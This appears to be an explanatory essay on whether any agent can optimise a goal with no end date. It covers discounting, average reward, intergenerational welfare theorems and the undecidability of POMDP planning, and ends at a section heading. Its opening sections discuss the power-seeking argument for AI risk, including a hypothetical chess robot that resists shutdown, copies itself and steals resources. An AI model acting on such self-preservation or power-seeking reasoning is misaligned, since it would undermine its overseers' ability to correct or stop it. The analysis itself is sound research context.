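# Can an intelligence be built to optimise a goal with no end date?

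## What a time horizon is, and what the question asks

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, a time horizon is the stretch of future that counts when planning or scoring a course of action. A chess player who wants to win tonight's game has a horizon of a few hours, and a pension fund has one of decades. Some goals seem to have no such limit. Nobody can finish calculating the digits of pi, and if the goal is to keep as many people alive as possible for ever, there is no date after which deaths stop mattering. It is an open question whether any mind or machine could optimise such a goal, or whether everything people can build optimises quantities that ignore whatever happens after some point.

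The answer bears on a well-known argument that advanced AI systems might take power from humanity. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out that argument in six premises. In outline, people will be able to build capable AI agents and will have strong reasons to do so. Agents with the goals their makers intended will be much harder to build than agents with other goals that still look attractive to use. Some of the agents with unintended goals will seek power over humans, and the problem will grow until humanity loses all control, which would be a catastrophe. The time horizon is easy to miss in that outline. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, makes it plainer in its introduction *Risks from power-seeking AI systems*, where it writes in a heading that AIs "with long-term goals may be inclined to seek power".

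The argument that an agent's goals will lead it to seek power rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that the same means are useful for many different final goals. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its usual wording: certain instrumental values would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal, for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom argues that an agent whose final goal "extends some way into the future" has a reason to survive, because it can serve the goal later if it still exists. Without that future part of the goal, the agent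 would not have this reason.

Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay on when AI systems would seek power, lists an "adequate time horizon" among the prerequisites. The system must care about consequences far enough ahead to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might do better with stolen computing power, but it may have no time to steal any. A faster system can meet this condition with a shorter horizon. The goal doesn't have to be endless; five years might be enough. Carlsmith (2024), in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, observed that older arguments tend to assume that the AI cares about the entire future of everything it could affect. He called this assumption a weak point, because building systems to do jobs such as making money over the next year does not obviously produce a concern that broad.

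A long horizon would not settle whether an AI system will seek power either. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help with many goals from the claim that agents will pursue it, and points out that agents have several goals at once. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank. An AI system could likewise have one goal that extends centuries ahead and others, about honesty or today's work, that outweigh it.

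### Agents, rewards and objectives

*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, Dean and Hanks, 1999) surveys the mathematics that AI researchers share with economists and control engineers for problems of this kind. In the survey, an agent is a decision-maker whose actions influence how a system moves from one state to the next. A state is a description of the system at one moment. A policy is a rule that gives the agent an action for every possible history of observations. A reward is a number assigned to a state. The running example is an office robot whose chores include fetching the mail. In one version, the robot earns 10 at every step on which no mail is waiting and it carries none, and 0 at every other step.

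Where a reward scores a moment, an objective scores a whole course of events. The simplest objective adds up the rewards from the start to some last step T:

V(h) = R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … + R(s_T)

Here h is a history, s₀ to s_T are the states along it, and R is the reward. In one history of six states, mail arrives, and the robot picks it up, carries it through the hall to the user's office and hands it over. That history scores 20, for the clear states at the beginning and the end, or 16 if each action other than standing still subtracts a point. The robot cannot foresee when mail will come, so any policy could lead to many histories. Boutilier and colleagues rank policies by expected score, which is the sum of each history's score multiplied by its probability under the policy. They call V a value function. Machine-learning researchers mostly use that name for a learned estimate of the future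 reward to expect from a situation, so calling V an "objective" avoids confusion.

### Finite, indefinite and infinite horizons

The T in that sum is the horizon. With a finite horizon, T is a fixed number and nothing that happens after step T counts. If the office robot's score covers a hundred steps, mail that sits in the mailroom from step 101 onwards doesn't lower its score.

Many tasks have an end but no fixed end date. A robot on its way to a room stops when it gets there, but nobody can say beforehand how many steps that will take. Boutilier and colleagues describe such problems as having an indefinite horizon. They model these problems with a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for the actions on the way, and a final state that the system never leaves and that brings no further reward or penalty.

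With an infinite horizon, what happens at every future time can count, so simply adding up the rewards no longer works. A robot that clears the mail within minutes and a robot that clears it once a month both collect their 10 points infinitely often. Both totals grow without limit, so comparing them doesn't show which robot is better. The usual fixes are to give later rewards less weight or to take the average reward per step. The most common fix is a discount that shrinks each reward by a fixed factor for every step of delay. Boutilier and colleagues point out that this discount also describes a robot that has the same chance of breaking down at each step. The same numbers can therefore represent an endless life in which later rewards matter less, or an ordinary sum over a life of uncertain length, so the line between infinite and indefinite horizons is partly a matter of interpretation.

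artint.info's *Agent Design Space*, a section of the AI textbook by David Poole and Alan Mackworth, sorts agents with the same three adjectives but applies them to how far ahead an agent looks when it decides what to do. A doctor who has time for one test before treatment plans two stages. An agent that has to get somewhere plans as far as its arrival and no further. The textbook's infinite case is the module that keeps a legged robot upright, which can never finish, because the robot could always fall over. That module has an endless job, yet it could probably do the job by looking a few seconds ahead, over and over. Running without end takes much less than weighing the distant future does. Poole and Mackworth also note that the parts of one machine can differ. Their delivery robot may keep its balance on an infinite horizon, take coffee to someone on an indefinite one and plan its work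 over a fixed number of hours, and then the robot as a whole has no single horizon.

### Four things called a horizon

Suppose a chess program searches twelve moves ahead, and its goal is to win the current game. Its makers trained it on the results of complete games, each of which would take a strong human player about four hours. Four different quantities in this description could be called a "horizon".

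| Horizon | What it measures | In the chess program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal horizon | How far ahead the outcomes lie that a system values for their own sake | The end of the current game |
| Planning horizon | How far ahead a system looks when it chooses an action | Twelve moves |
| Training horizon (the episode) | The stretch of time over which training rewards or penalises consequences | One game |
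| Task length | How long a skilled human would need for the task | About four hours |

At the tenth move, the end of the game may be fifty moves away, but the program searches only twelve moves ahead. It evaluates the positions it reaches with a value function, which is a learned estimate of the chance of winning from each position, and picks the move that does best against strong replies. A system with a short planning horizon can therefore work towards a result well beyond it. An observer who measured only the search depth would badly underestimate how far ahead that result lies.

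The training horizon describes how the makers produced the program. During training, the result of each game strengthens or weakens only the moves made in that game, so a move that tires the opponent and makes the next game easier earns no extra reward. Such a move would earn extra reward if the makers scored ten-game matches instead. The goal horizon describes the program that came out of training, and it may differ from the training horizon. Training on single games could produce a program that values winning only the current game, or one that values winning games in general and treats the current game as the next in an unending series. As long as nothing in one game affects another, the two programs make the same moves, and no one could tell them apart from the training results alone.

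Task length, unlike the others, measures human effort, so the game is a four-hour task even if the program plays its side in ten seconds. Researchers who measure AI agents often call task length the "time horizon", which can be confused with how far ahead a program's goal extends. A program that completes four-hour tasks may have a goal that extends only to the next move, and one that runs for a year may play thousands of games with a goal that extends only to the end of the current one.

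A well-known example from the literature on AI risk depends on the goal's time horizon. In a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro warned that a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and steal resources, unless its designers took great care. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he reasoned more briefly that a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it plays none when it is off. The robot has this reason to stay on after the current game only if its goal extends beyond that game. "Play good chess" has no last game, so a shutdown at any point would prevent all the chess the robot would have played afterwards. A program that values only the current game has this reason to avoid being switched off only until the game ends.

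*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University website, raises a different objection. It argues that a chess program's goal has no meaning outside the space of moves the program searches, so the program could never arrive at a plan that involves the switch. This is true of an ordinary chess program, however long its goal horizon, because its model contains only a board. The objection is much weaker against a system whose model includes the room, the plug and the person reaching for it.

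### Three claims of different strength

Someone who doubts that anything optimises an endless objective could have any of these claims in mind:

- No existing system does so.
- No system that anyone could build would do so exactly.
- No system that anyone could build would do so even approximately.

A system optimises an objective exactly if it follows a policy that no other policy beats on expected score. It optimises the objective approximately if its expected score falls short of the best by no more than a small, stated margin. If even approximate optimisation is impossible, then exact optimisation is impossible too, and no existing system does either. But if a survey of every AI system now running found only short horizons, that would not show that longer ones are impossible, because an engineer could still build such a system next year.

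Taken literally, the claim about existing systems is too easy to refute. Boutilier and colleagues give their mail robot a discounted, infinite-horizon objective in a world of only 20 states, which is small enough for an ordinary computer to find the best policy. But with their discount of 0.9 per step, everything after the first 44 steps is worth less than 1% of the maximum possible total. Anyone who makes the claim in earnest must mean objectives about the real world, in which distant outcomes matter enough to change present choices. One way to test for such an objective is to hold the near future fixed, change what will happen after a certain date, and see whether the system chooses differently. The results support the claim if the system's choices stop responding once the payoff is delayed beyond some point, and count against it if they still respond at delays of ten, a hundred and a thousand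 years. Such tests could not distinguish an endless horizon from one of ten thousand years, so evidence about how the makers designed and trained the system is also needed.

Carlsmith sees no strong argument that AI systems with truly unbounded horizons would be commercially useful. He thinks many of the tasks people want done are short, though he grants exceptions such as helping a company grow over five years or managing a retirement portfolio. He also describes how a system might acquire an unbounded concern that its designers never intended, such as a version of "harmlessness" that includes minimising harm in the distant future. Weak demand would help explain why nobody had built a system that optimises a goal with no end date, but it is not evidence that such a system can't be built.

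The claim about exact optimisation needs a proof, or at least an argument from physics, that no possible machine could do the calculation. A method that finds the best policy for an endless future in a finite time would count against the claim, and such methods exist for small models. artint.info's *Retrospect and Prospect*, from an earlier edition of Poole and Mackworth's textbook, notes that Markov decision processes, the framework behind the mail robot, can handle infinite-stage problems. But the framework works with whole states and assumes that the agent can fully observe the current one. An agent in the open world can rarely do that, and it faces far too many states to list, so a serious case for the claim has to concern such agents. The fact that every machine wears out does not prove the claim, because an agent's goal horizon can extend past its own end, as it does for people who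 write wills.

Approximation matters most for the argument about power, because a system could do great harm with a policy well short of perfect. A guarantee that planning only a finite distance ahead loses little reward would count against the third claim. The mail robot has such a guarantee if its actions carry no penalty, since a planner that ignores everything after the first 44 steps then loses less than one point in 100. The guarantee holds because the discount makes distant rewards count for almost nothing, which is odd for a goal that was meant never to end. Support for the claim would have to come from objectives that don't shrink the weight of later rewards this way. The long-run average reward per step is the extreme case, because the rewards from any finite period, even the first thousand years, contribute nothing to it. This does no harm in an office where every week resembles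 the last, because a robot that handles the mail well now also does well on the average. But if the world changes permanently, an agent may learn almost nothing from this week's rewards about the later ones that determine its score.

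## Defining a goal over endless time

An endless goal needs a rule for comparing endless futures. A plain sum of rewards doesn't work because an agent that earns 2 at every step and an agent that earns 1 both have an infinite total, as with the two mail robots. If gains and losses of 1 alternate, the running total goes 1, 0, 1, 0 and never settles on a value. Economists, engineers and AI researchers have several fixes, but each also changes the goal.

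### Geometric discounting

With the discount factor written as γ, a number between 0 and 1, the discounted total is:

V = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, V can't exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Rewards after the first H steps add at most γ^H/(1 − γ), a fraction γ^H of that maximum. Solving 0.99^H = 0.01 gives H ≈ 458.2, so the first 459 steps account for 99% of the maximum. This number rises to 4,603 steps when γ = 0.999 and 46,050 when γ = 0.9999, but it is finite for every γ below 1.

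The mail robot's guarantee follows from the same arithmetic. A planner that looks H steps ahead picks a policy that no other policy beats over those steps, so the best policy over endless time can gain an advantage only after step H.

At any given moment, a discounting agent can be treated as finite-horizon to within any chosen margin, but its horizon moves forward with it. An agent with a fixed deadline at step 459 has nothing left to optimise at step 460, whereas the discounting agent still has 459 steps ahead that carry 99% of the remaining weight, and it never reaches a last step. The bound on the total also requires rewards to stay below some ceiling. If the available reward grows by 2% per step, each weighted reward is 0.99 × 1.02 ≈ 1.01 times the one before, and the total is infinite again. γ sets the horizon in steps, so its length in calendar time depends on the length of a step: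 459 one-second steps take under eight minutes, while one-year steps take 459 years.

Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, objects that geometric discounting only appears to avoid an arbitrary horizon. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.95 can't usefully plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. For every horizon there is a task that needs a longer one, just as looking five moves ahead is enough for noughts and crosses but not for chess.

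### Discounting as a chance of ending

The mail robot's discount could also represent a constant chance of breaking down. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) mentions a philosophical justification for γ in which the agent dies with probability 1 − γ at each step and doesn't care what happens afterwards. With a 1% risk per step, the agent lives 100 steps on average and survives t steps with probability 0.99^t. Its expected total is therefore the discounted sum, even though it weighs every moment of its life equally.

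The two readings lead to different choices when the agent can change the risk. If the 1% is a real risk, such as falling down a staircase, then a handrail that halves it doubles the robot's expected life to 200 steps, so the robot has a reason to install one. If the stairs are safe and γ only reflects how little the robot cares about later rewards, the robot gains nothing from the handrail. So we can't tell from the formula alone how much an agent gains from protecting itself.

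The risk may also be uncertain. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) credits Sozou (1998) and Dasgupta and Maskin (2005) with interpreting discount functions as this kind of uncertainty. If an agent thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 0.1% per step, the weight it gives the future falls by about 5% over the first step. After a hundred steps, the weight falls by only about 0.1% per step, because an agent that has survived that long almost certainly faces the lower risk. No single γ describes this changing rate. If the agent sees even a one-in-a-million chance that there is no risk at all, the expected value of the plain sum is again infinite for any policy that would keep earning 1 per step in that case.

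### Average reward

Written out, the long-run average reward per step is:

U = limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_m)/m as m grows

The long-run average reward separates the agent that earns 2 from the agent that earns 1 without favouring early rewards. But losses over any finite period can leave the average unchanged, and even infinitely many losses may not lower it. If an agent earns 0 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 1 at all other steps, its average is still 1 because the losses become increasingly rare. The average therefore also permits procrastination. Putting off a permanent improvement by one more day never lowers the average, but putting it off every day means that the improvement never comes.

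The average reward may also have no limit. In one of Hutter's examples, the agent's reward is 1 on the first step, 0 on each of the next two, 1 on each of the next four, 0 on each of the next eight, and so on, so the average keeps swinging between one third and two thirds.

Hutter's main theorem connects average reward with discounted reward. It applies to any weights that never increase and have a finite sum. If the weighted average of future rewards settles on a value as the agent gets older, and the plain average does too, the two values are equal. But they don't always both settle. With rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, the plain average settles at one half, while the geometrically weighted average keeps alternating because the next reward always has the largest weight.

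### Overtaking and Blackwell optimality

An economist who doesn't want to discount later rewards or ignore early losses can compare running totals. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, from some step on, A's total is never behind. The streams 2, 1, 1, 1, … and 1, 1, 1, 1, … have the same long-run average, but this overtaking rule ranks the first higher because its total stays ahead by 1. The rule can't rank two streams if each keeps overtaking the other. For example, if A is 1, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, … and B is 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, …, the totals are 1, 1, 3, 3, 5, 5, … for A and 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6, … for B, so each is ahead half the time.

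Blackwell optimality, named after the statistician David Blackwell, uses discounting without fixing a discount factor. A policy is Blackwell optimal if, for some threshold below 1, it is best for every γ between that threshold and 1. By this test, A is the better of the two streams above, because its discounted total is higher by (1 − γ)/(1 + γ). That difference is about 0.005 at γ = 0.99 and shrinks towards zero as γ approaches 1, but it is always positive.

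Blackwell proved in 1962 that if the world has finitely many states and the agent finitely many actions, some policy is best for every discount factor γ close enough to 1. This covers the mail robot, with its 20 states, so small closed worlds have a good undiscounted objective with a best policy. In other worlds, such a policy may not exist. For example, one option might give a reward of ½ at every step, and another might give Hutter's stream of ones and zeros in runs of doubling length. As γ rises towards 1, the preference keeps switching between the two. The overtaking rule can't rank them either.

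### Horizons that grow with age

Geometric weights fall by the same proportion at every step, which is why the horizon never changes. Hutter recommends weights of 1/k² for step k, counted from the start of the agent's life. The nearly identical weights 1/(k(k + 1)) are easier to sum, because the weights from step k onwards add up to exactly 1/k. At age k, half of the remaining weight therefore lies within the next k steps. Hutter remarks that people seem to plan in roughly this way, since someone aged k years rarely plans more than k years ahead.

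*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) defines an effective horizon as the smallest number of steps after which at most a share ε of the remaining weight is left. With ε at 1%, the two kinds of discounting compare as follows.

| Age of the agent (steps) | Effective horizon, geometric with γ = 0.99 | Effective horizon, weights 1/(k(k + 1)) |
| --- | --- | --- |
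| 1 | 459 | 99 |
| 100 | 459 | 9,900 |
| 10,000 | 459 | 990,000 |

At every age the horizon is finite, so a planner that looks far enough ahead would again lose almost nothing. But no single look-ahead is long enough for the agent's whole life, as one would be under geometric discounting. This makes it harder to defend the claim that every goal with no end date is really a finite-horizon goal.

A growing horizon also changes what is worth learning. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* considers an agent that doesn't know how its world works. The agent could act at random for a while, estimate what each action does, and then follow the best policy for its estimate. With γ = 0.99, a hundred steps of experiment use up 63% of the remaining weight at any age, so the agent may reasonably keep following a poor policy instead. With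 weights of 1/(k(k + 1)), the same experiment at age one million uses up 0.01%. Hutter proves that an agent with a suitable growing horizon can, in the limit, do as well as if it had known the world all along. The proof covers worlds with finitely many states in which some policy keeps returning to every state. Hutter concedes in the later paper that the real world isn't like that, and gives losing an arm as an example of an irreversible event.

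Hutter's most far-sighted proposal is the universal discount. It gives step k the weight 2^(−K(k)), where K(k) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that prints the number k. The weights have a finite sum, but because some enormous numbers have very short programs, they shrink so slowly that no computable function gives an upper limit for the half-weight horizon at every age. Suppose one did. Jumping ahead by that limit n times would then lead to a step from which at most 1/2ⁿ of the total weight remained. But a program can calculate that step from n, so the step's weight alone is not much below 1/n, which contradicts the 1/2ⁿ limit once n is large.

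A strange drawback of this weighting is that a reward at step one billion counts for much more than one a few thousand steps earlier, because a billion can be produced by a shorter program than most numbers near it. The weights also depend on the programming language, and no program can calculate all of them exactly.

### Plans that the agent will later abandon

Weights of 1/k² work only if the agent counts k from a fixed starting point. Suppose it instead counts k from the current step, and must choose between a reward of 1 at step 10 and a reward of 2 at step 11. At step 0, the rewards are worth 1/100 and 2/121, so it plans to wait for the larger one. At step 9, they are one and two steps away and worth 1 and 2/4, so it takes the smaller one. If it always counts from step 0, the values stay at 1/100 and 2/121, and it still waits for the larger reward.

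Lattimore and Hutter call an agent time-consistent if it never revises its plans in this way, in any environment. They prove that this happens exactly when the agent's weights at every later time are its original weights for the remaining steps, all multiplied by the same positive number. A fixed deadline meets this condition, and so do weights of 1/k² if k is counted from a fixed starting point. The economist Robert Strotz had shown in the 1950s that if weights depend only on delay, geometric discounting is the only consistent choice. This also follows from Lattimore and Hutter's condition, because each passing step brings every reward one step closer, and the relative weights then stay the same only if the ratio between the weights at neighbouring delays is equal at all delays.

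Inconsistency can leave an agent with no reward at all. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, an agent can collect a single reward, worth 1/2 at step one, 2/3 at step two, 3/4 at step three and so on. An agent that always gives equal weight to the present step and the next one, and none to later steps, will plan to collect at the next step. When that step comes, it makes the same plan again, so it never collects anything. A longer window doesn't help, because an agent that gave equal weight to the next 459 steps would also keep waiting for the last step in its window. Geometric weights cut off at step 459 are much safer because they are almost zero by then, and Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent whose weights are nearly consistent loses little. Many game-playing programs search to a fixed depth without serious trouble, presumably because few games reward endless delay.

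An agent that knew about its inconsistency could treat its later selves as other players in a game. In the example, this game has two stable arrangements, in which the agent is ready to collect either at every odd step or at every even step. The self at step one prefers the even arrangement because the agent then collects 2/3 at step two rather than 1/2 at step one.

### The wine that always improves

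Even a fully consistent agent may have no best option. The philosopher John Pollock imagined an immortal who owns a bottle of wine that gets better for ever. Whenever she opens it, she would have done better to wait a little longer, and if she never opens it she gets nothing.

With Lattimore and Hutter's rewards of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and no discounting, collecting at step 100 beats collecting at step 99, and a later step is always better still. The overtaking rule therefore ranks every pair of dates correctly, but no date is best. Hutter reaches the same result, which he summarises as "Immortal agents are lazy", from almost identical rewards by starting with a fixed lifespan. The agent waits until its last step to collect, so as the lifespan grows without limit, so does the wait.

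Geometric discounting does give a best time to collect, but that time depends entirely on γ. With γ = 0.99 it is step nine or ten, which tie exactly, and with γ = 0.9999 it is step 99 or 100. No policy is best for every γ close to 1, so none is Blackwell optimal. Blackwell's theorem doesn't apply here because the wine has infinitely many possible ages, so the world has infinitely many states.

How serious this problem is depends on whether the value has an upper limit. In the example, no wine is worth more than 1, so an agent that collects at step 99 gets within 1% of any higher value it could have had. It can optimise approximately, but not exactly. If the wine's value grew without limit, every choice would fall short of some alternative by an arbitrarily large margin, so even approximate optimisation would be meaningless.

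### Treating all times equally

A goal with no end date might seem to require that no period matters more than another merely because of its date. Economists who study justice between generations have worked out how much of this is possible. They compare endless streams of welfare, with one entry per generation, and impose two conditions. Anonymity means swapping the welfare of any two generations leaves a stream as good as before. Strong Pareto means a stream is better if at least one generation is better off and none is worse off.

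Dubey, Laguzzi and Ruscitti (2020) summarise later results in *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders*. Diamond showed in 1965 that if welfare can take any value from 0 to 1, no ranking of all streams that satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto can be continuous, meaning that small changes in every generation's welfare never cause a jump in the ranking. Basu and Mitra showed in 2003 that, even without requiring continuity, no function that assigns each stream a real number can satisfy both conditions if welfare can take at least two values.

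Dubey and colleagues use a similar technique for a weaker version of Pareto. For every real number r between 0 and 1, they construct two streams of zeros and ones, one better than the other, so any scoring function must leave a gap between their scores. They arrange the streams so that the gaps for different values of r never overlap, using anonymity to swap entries where necessary. Every gap contains a fraction, and because the gaps don't overlap, these fractions are all different. That would require at least as many fractions as there are real numbers between 0 and 1, but there are fewer, so no such scoring function can exist.

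A ranking doesn't need numbers, and Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking satisfying both conditions exists for welfare between 0 and 1. His proof uses the axiom of choice, which asserts that certain objects exist without constructing them. Zame (2007) and Lauwers (2010) showed that this is unavoidable, because any such ranking could be used to derive a set without a well-defined size (Zame) or a collection of sets with a similarly intractable structure (Lauwers), and nobody can describe such objects explicitly. So no one can write the ranking down, and an engineer couldn't put it into a machine.

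Each of the repairs above gives up strong Pareto, anonymity or a complete ranking. Geometric and 1/k² weights satisfy strong Pareto but not anonymity, since they favour early dates. The average satisfies anonymity but not strong Pareto, since a gain to one generation leaves it unchanged. Overtaking satisfies both conditions for the pairs of outcomes it ranks, but it leaves some pairs unranked.

Weaker conditions can sometimes be met. *On social welfare orders satisfying anonymity and asymptotic density-one Pareto* (2020) requires a strict preference only if the share of generations that gain approaches 100% and none loses. Under that condition, either an explicit scoring formula exists or no ranking can be explicitly described. The latest result, *A Social Welfare Function Satisfying Anonymity and Almost Weak Pareto* (Dubey and Laguzzi, 2026), requires a strict preference only if all but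 finitely many generations gain and none loses. A scoring function that also satisfies anonymity then exists exactly when the possible welfare levels contain no subset ordered like the integers, with neither a lowest nor a highest member. Such a function exists for the levels 1, 2, 3, …, but not for the full range from 0 to 1, which contains the values …, 1/8, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4, 7/8, ….

Dubey and Laguzzi build the function for levels 1, 2, 3, … by counting generations. The stream with fewer generations at level 1 ranks higher. If the counts are equal and finite, the stream with fewer at level 2 ranks higher, and so on. This rule is fully explicit, but few people would want a machine to follow it. It ranks a world in which every generation lives at level 2 above one in which a single generation lives at level 1 and all the others at level one million. And if infinitely many generations live at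 level 1, the levels of the rest make no difference.

These theorems rule out a general-purpose objective that scores every conceivable future, treats all times equally and gives every improvement a higher score. A single agent does not need an objective that meets all these conditions. Its endless goal may favour some dates, and it has to compare only the futures it can bring about. In a small closed world, Blackwell's policy is enough.

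### Would a bounded utility avoid the problem?

A defender of endless goals might reply that the trouble comes from adding up value over time, and that each complete, endless history could instead be given a single utility between 0 and 1. Expected utilities would then always be finite. The agent would also be time-consistent, because it would judge each whole history by one fixed score rather than by weights that shift as the agent moves through time.

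But a bound alone isn't enough. The formula S/(1 + S) converts the plain sum S to a score from 0 to 1, but every history with an infinite sum scores exactly 1, so those histories still tie. Basu and Mitra's theorem also holds for both bounded and unbounded functions. The wine paradox remains too, since the wine's utilities of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on were never above 1.

Lattimore and Hutter prove that a best policy exists if two conditions hold. The agent must have finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, and the value of a policy must be continuous, meaning that two policies that agree for long enough must have close values. The wine example fails the second condition, because "open it at step one million" and "never open it" agree for almost a million steps, but one is worth nearly 1 and the other 0. Requiring continuity undermines the reply, however, because it brings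 back a finite horizon. With finitely many actions and observations, a continuous utility implies that for any margin there is some date after which nothing can change the utility by more than that margin. A planner that looked only that far ahead would do almost as well as one that considered all of time.

Some goals escape this dilemma. Suppose the utility is 1 if a certain lamp never goes out and 0 if it ever does. This goal is well defined, since the utility is bounded and a best policy exists, but no finite planning horizon is long enough for it. A planner that considered only the first million steps might use up the oil by the millionth, so that the lamp goes out at the next step and the utility is 0.

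Suppose the lamp has at least a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, whatever the agent does. The lamp will then almost surely fail some day, so every policy has an expected utility of 0 under the lamp goal, and the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. The agent has something to optimise only if it can reduce the risk over time, fast enough that the risks of all future steps add up to a finite total.

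## Whether a computer can optimise an endless goal

Keeping a lamp lit for ever is a well-defined goal, and it may have a best policy. A computer may be unable to find that policy, even with a perfect description of its world. If it also has to learn how the world works, it has only finite experience to learn from, and gathering more may be dangerous.

### Planning without seeing everything

The mail robot's problem is easy because the robot always sees which state it is in. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2001), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that such an agent gains nothing from remembering the past. If the goal is to maximise discounted or average reward, some policy with one fixed action per state does as well as any other policy. With 20 states and four actions, there are about a trillion such policies, so a computer could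 in principle try them all. Much faster methods have existed since the 1950s.

Suppose the robot can't see into the mailroom from the hall. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models this by adding a set of observations and a rule for which observation each state produces. Several states can produce the same observation, so the robot can only keep a belief, meaning a probability for each state, and update it. If new mail arrives with probability 0.1 per step, the chance that some is waiting is 10% one step after the robot emptied the room, 19% after two steps and 27% after three. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so the robot can't go through them one by one and choose an action for each.

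In the extreme case the agent observes nothing, so a plan is a list of actions. Boutilier and colleagues call this the simplest problem in probabilistic planning, yet it is undecidable, meaning no program can answer every instance correctly in finite time. Madani, Hanks and Condon proved this in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* (2003) and extended it to POMDPs with an infinite horizon. Their theorem concerns whether any policy has an expected score above a given number. It covers total reward with or without discounting, average reward, and "state avoidance", where the agent must stay out of certain states, as in the goal of keeping the lamp lit.

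### How a plan can contain a computation

The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever halt. The conference version, *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (Madani, Hanks and Condon, 1999), adapts an older theorem about probabilistic finite automata. Such an automaton reads a word letter by letter, moves between a fixed number of states partly by chance, and accepts the word if it finishes in one of certain states. If the letters are actions, a word is a plan, and asking whether some word is accepted with probability above a threshold is the same as asking whether some blind plan succeeds with probability above that threshold.

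To connect this with halting, we can take any program and let the word be a complete record of its run, from the first step to the last. The automaton has to check that each step follows from the one before, but the record may contain numbers of any size, and an automaton with a thousand states can't count to a million.

An automaton can get round this limit by flipping coins. Lipton (2009), in *the unbounded power of randomness*, describes a trick by the computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds for testing whether a run of a's is as long as a run of b's. The automaton first checks that the two lengths leave the same remainder when divided by 1,000, so if they differ, they differ by at least 1,000. It then flips a coin for every letter, and a run wins if all its coins land heads. Runs of equal length win equally often, but a run 1,000 letters longer than the other wins 2¹⁰⁰⁰ times less often.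 The automaton repeats the flips until one run has 100 wins, and it accepts the lengths as equal if the other has won at least once.

Unlike Freivalds's automaton, which can reread the word, an agent can't go back over its actions, so the plan has to repeat the whole record many times. *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* (2026) contains a recent form of the argument. If the program halts, enough repetitions of its true record push the probability of success above the threshold. If it never halts, every supposed record contains a mistake, and no plan gets above the threshold. Anyone who could always decide whether some plan gets above the threshold could therefore solve the halting problem.

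The horizon matters because it limits the length of the plan. With two actions and 100 steps there are 2¹⁰⁰ blind plans, a huge but finite number, so a computer could in principle test them all. Without a limit, even if a computer has tested every plan up to a billion steps long and found no good one, a longer plan might still work.

### Settling for nearly the best

Under discounting, the theorem is much less limiting than it sounds. A planner can estimate the best score to within any margin by cutting off the discounted sum at a late enough step and testing the finitely many plans up to that point. Suppose the question is whether the best score exceeds 50. A close enough estimate settles this if the best score is 50.1 or 49.9. The calculation goes on for ever only if the best score is exactly 50, and the problem is undecidable only because such ties are possible.

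Sources disagree on whether even near-optimal solutions to the discounted problem are undecidable. Boutilier and colleagues say they are. In their 1999 abstract, Madani and colleagues claim, without restricting the type of objective, that approximation is undecidable, but in their 2003 abstract they claim this only for undiscounted objectives. The 2003 wording is right if approximation means coming within a fixed margin of the best score.

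Without discounting, no program can estimate the best achievable average reward to within 0.4 for every blind planning problem. Lusena and colleagues show how to turn any program into such a problem, with an average reward between 0 and 1. If the program halts, one plan scores at least 0.99 and every other plan at most 0.01. If it doesn't halt, every plan scores at most 0.01. (The gap can be made as close to 1 as one likes.) An estimate within 0.4 of the best score would therefore reveal whether the program halts, which no program can determine in every case.

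*Complexity of Probabilistic Planning under Average Rewards* argues that average reward is the most relevant measure for autonomous robots and internet agents, because they take very many actions and usually have no natural discount factor or last step.

| What the agent sees and optimises | Deciding whether some policy beats a given score | Approximating the best score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full state; infinite horizon, discounted or average reward | Fast | Fast |
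| Part of the state; finite horizon | Possible, but can be very slow | Possible, but can be very slow |
| Part of the state; infinite horizon, discounted reward | Undecidable | Possible to within any fixed margin |
| Part of the state; infinite horizon, undiscounted total or average reward | Undecidable | Impossible in general |

A finite horizon makes the problem solvable, but not practical to solve. Lusena and colleagues prove that a fast method could guarantee a score within a fixed percentage of the best for every finite-horizon POMDP only if P = PSPACE. That would mean a computer could quickly solve every problem that needs only a moderate amount of memory, which few computer scientists believe. Restricting the agent to policies without memory doesn't help much, because a fast guaranteed approximation would then require P = NP, which most of them also doubt. Real planners therefore use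 methods without such guarantees well before it matters whether the horizon is long or endless.

### Learning from a finite amount of experience

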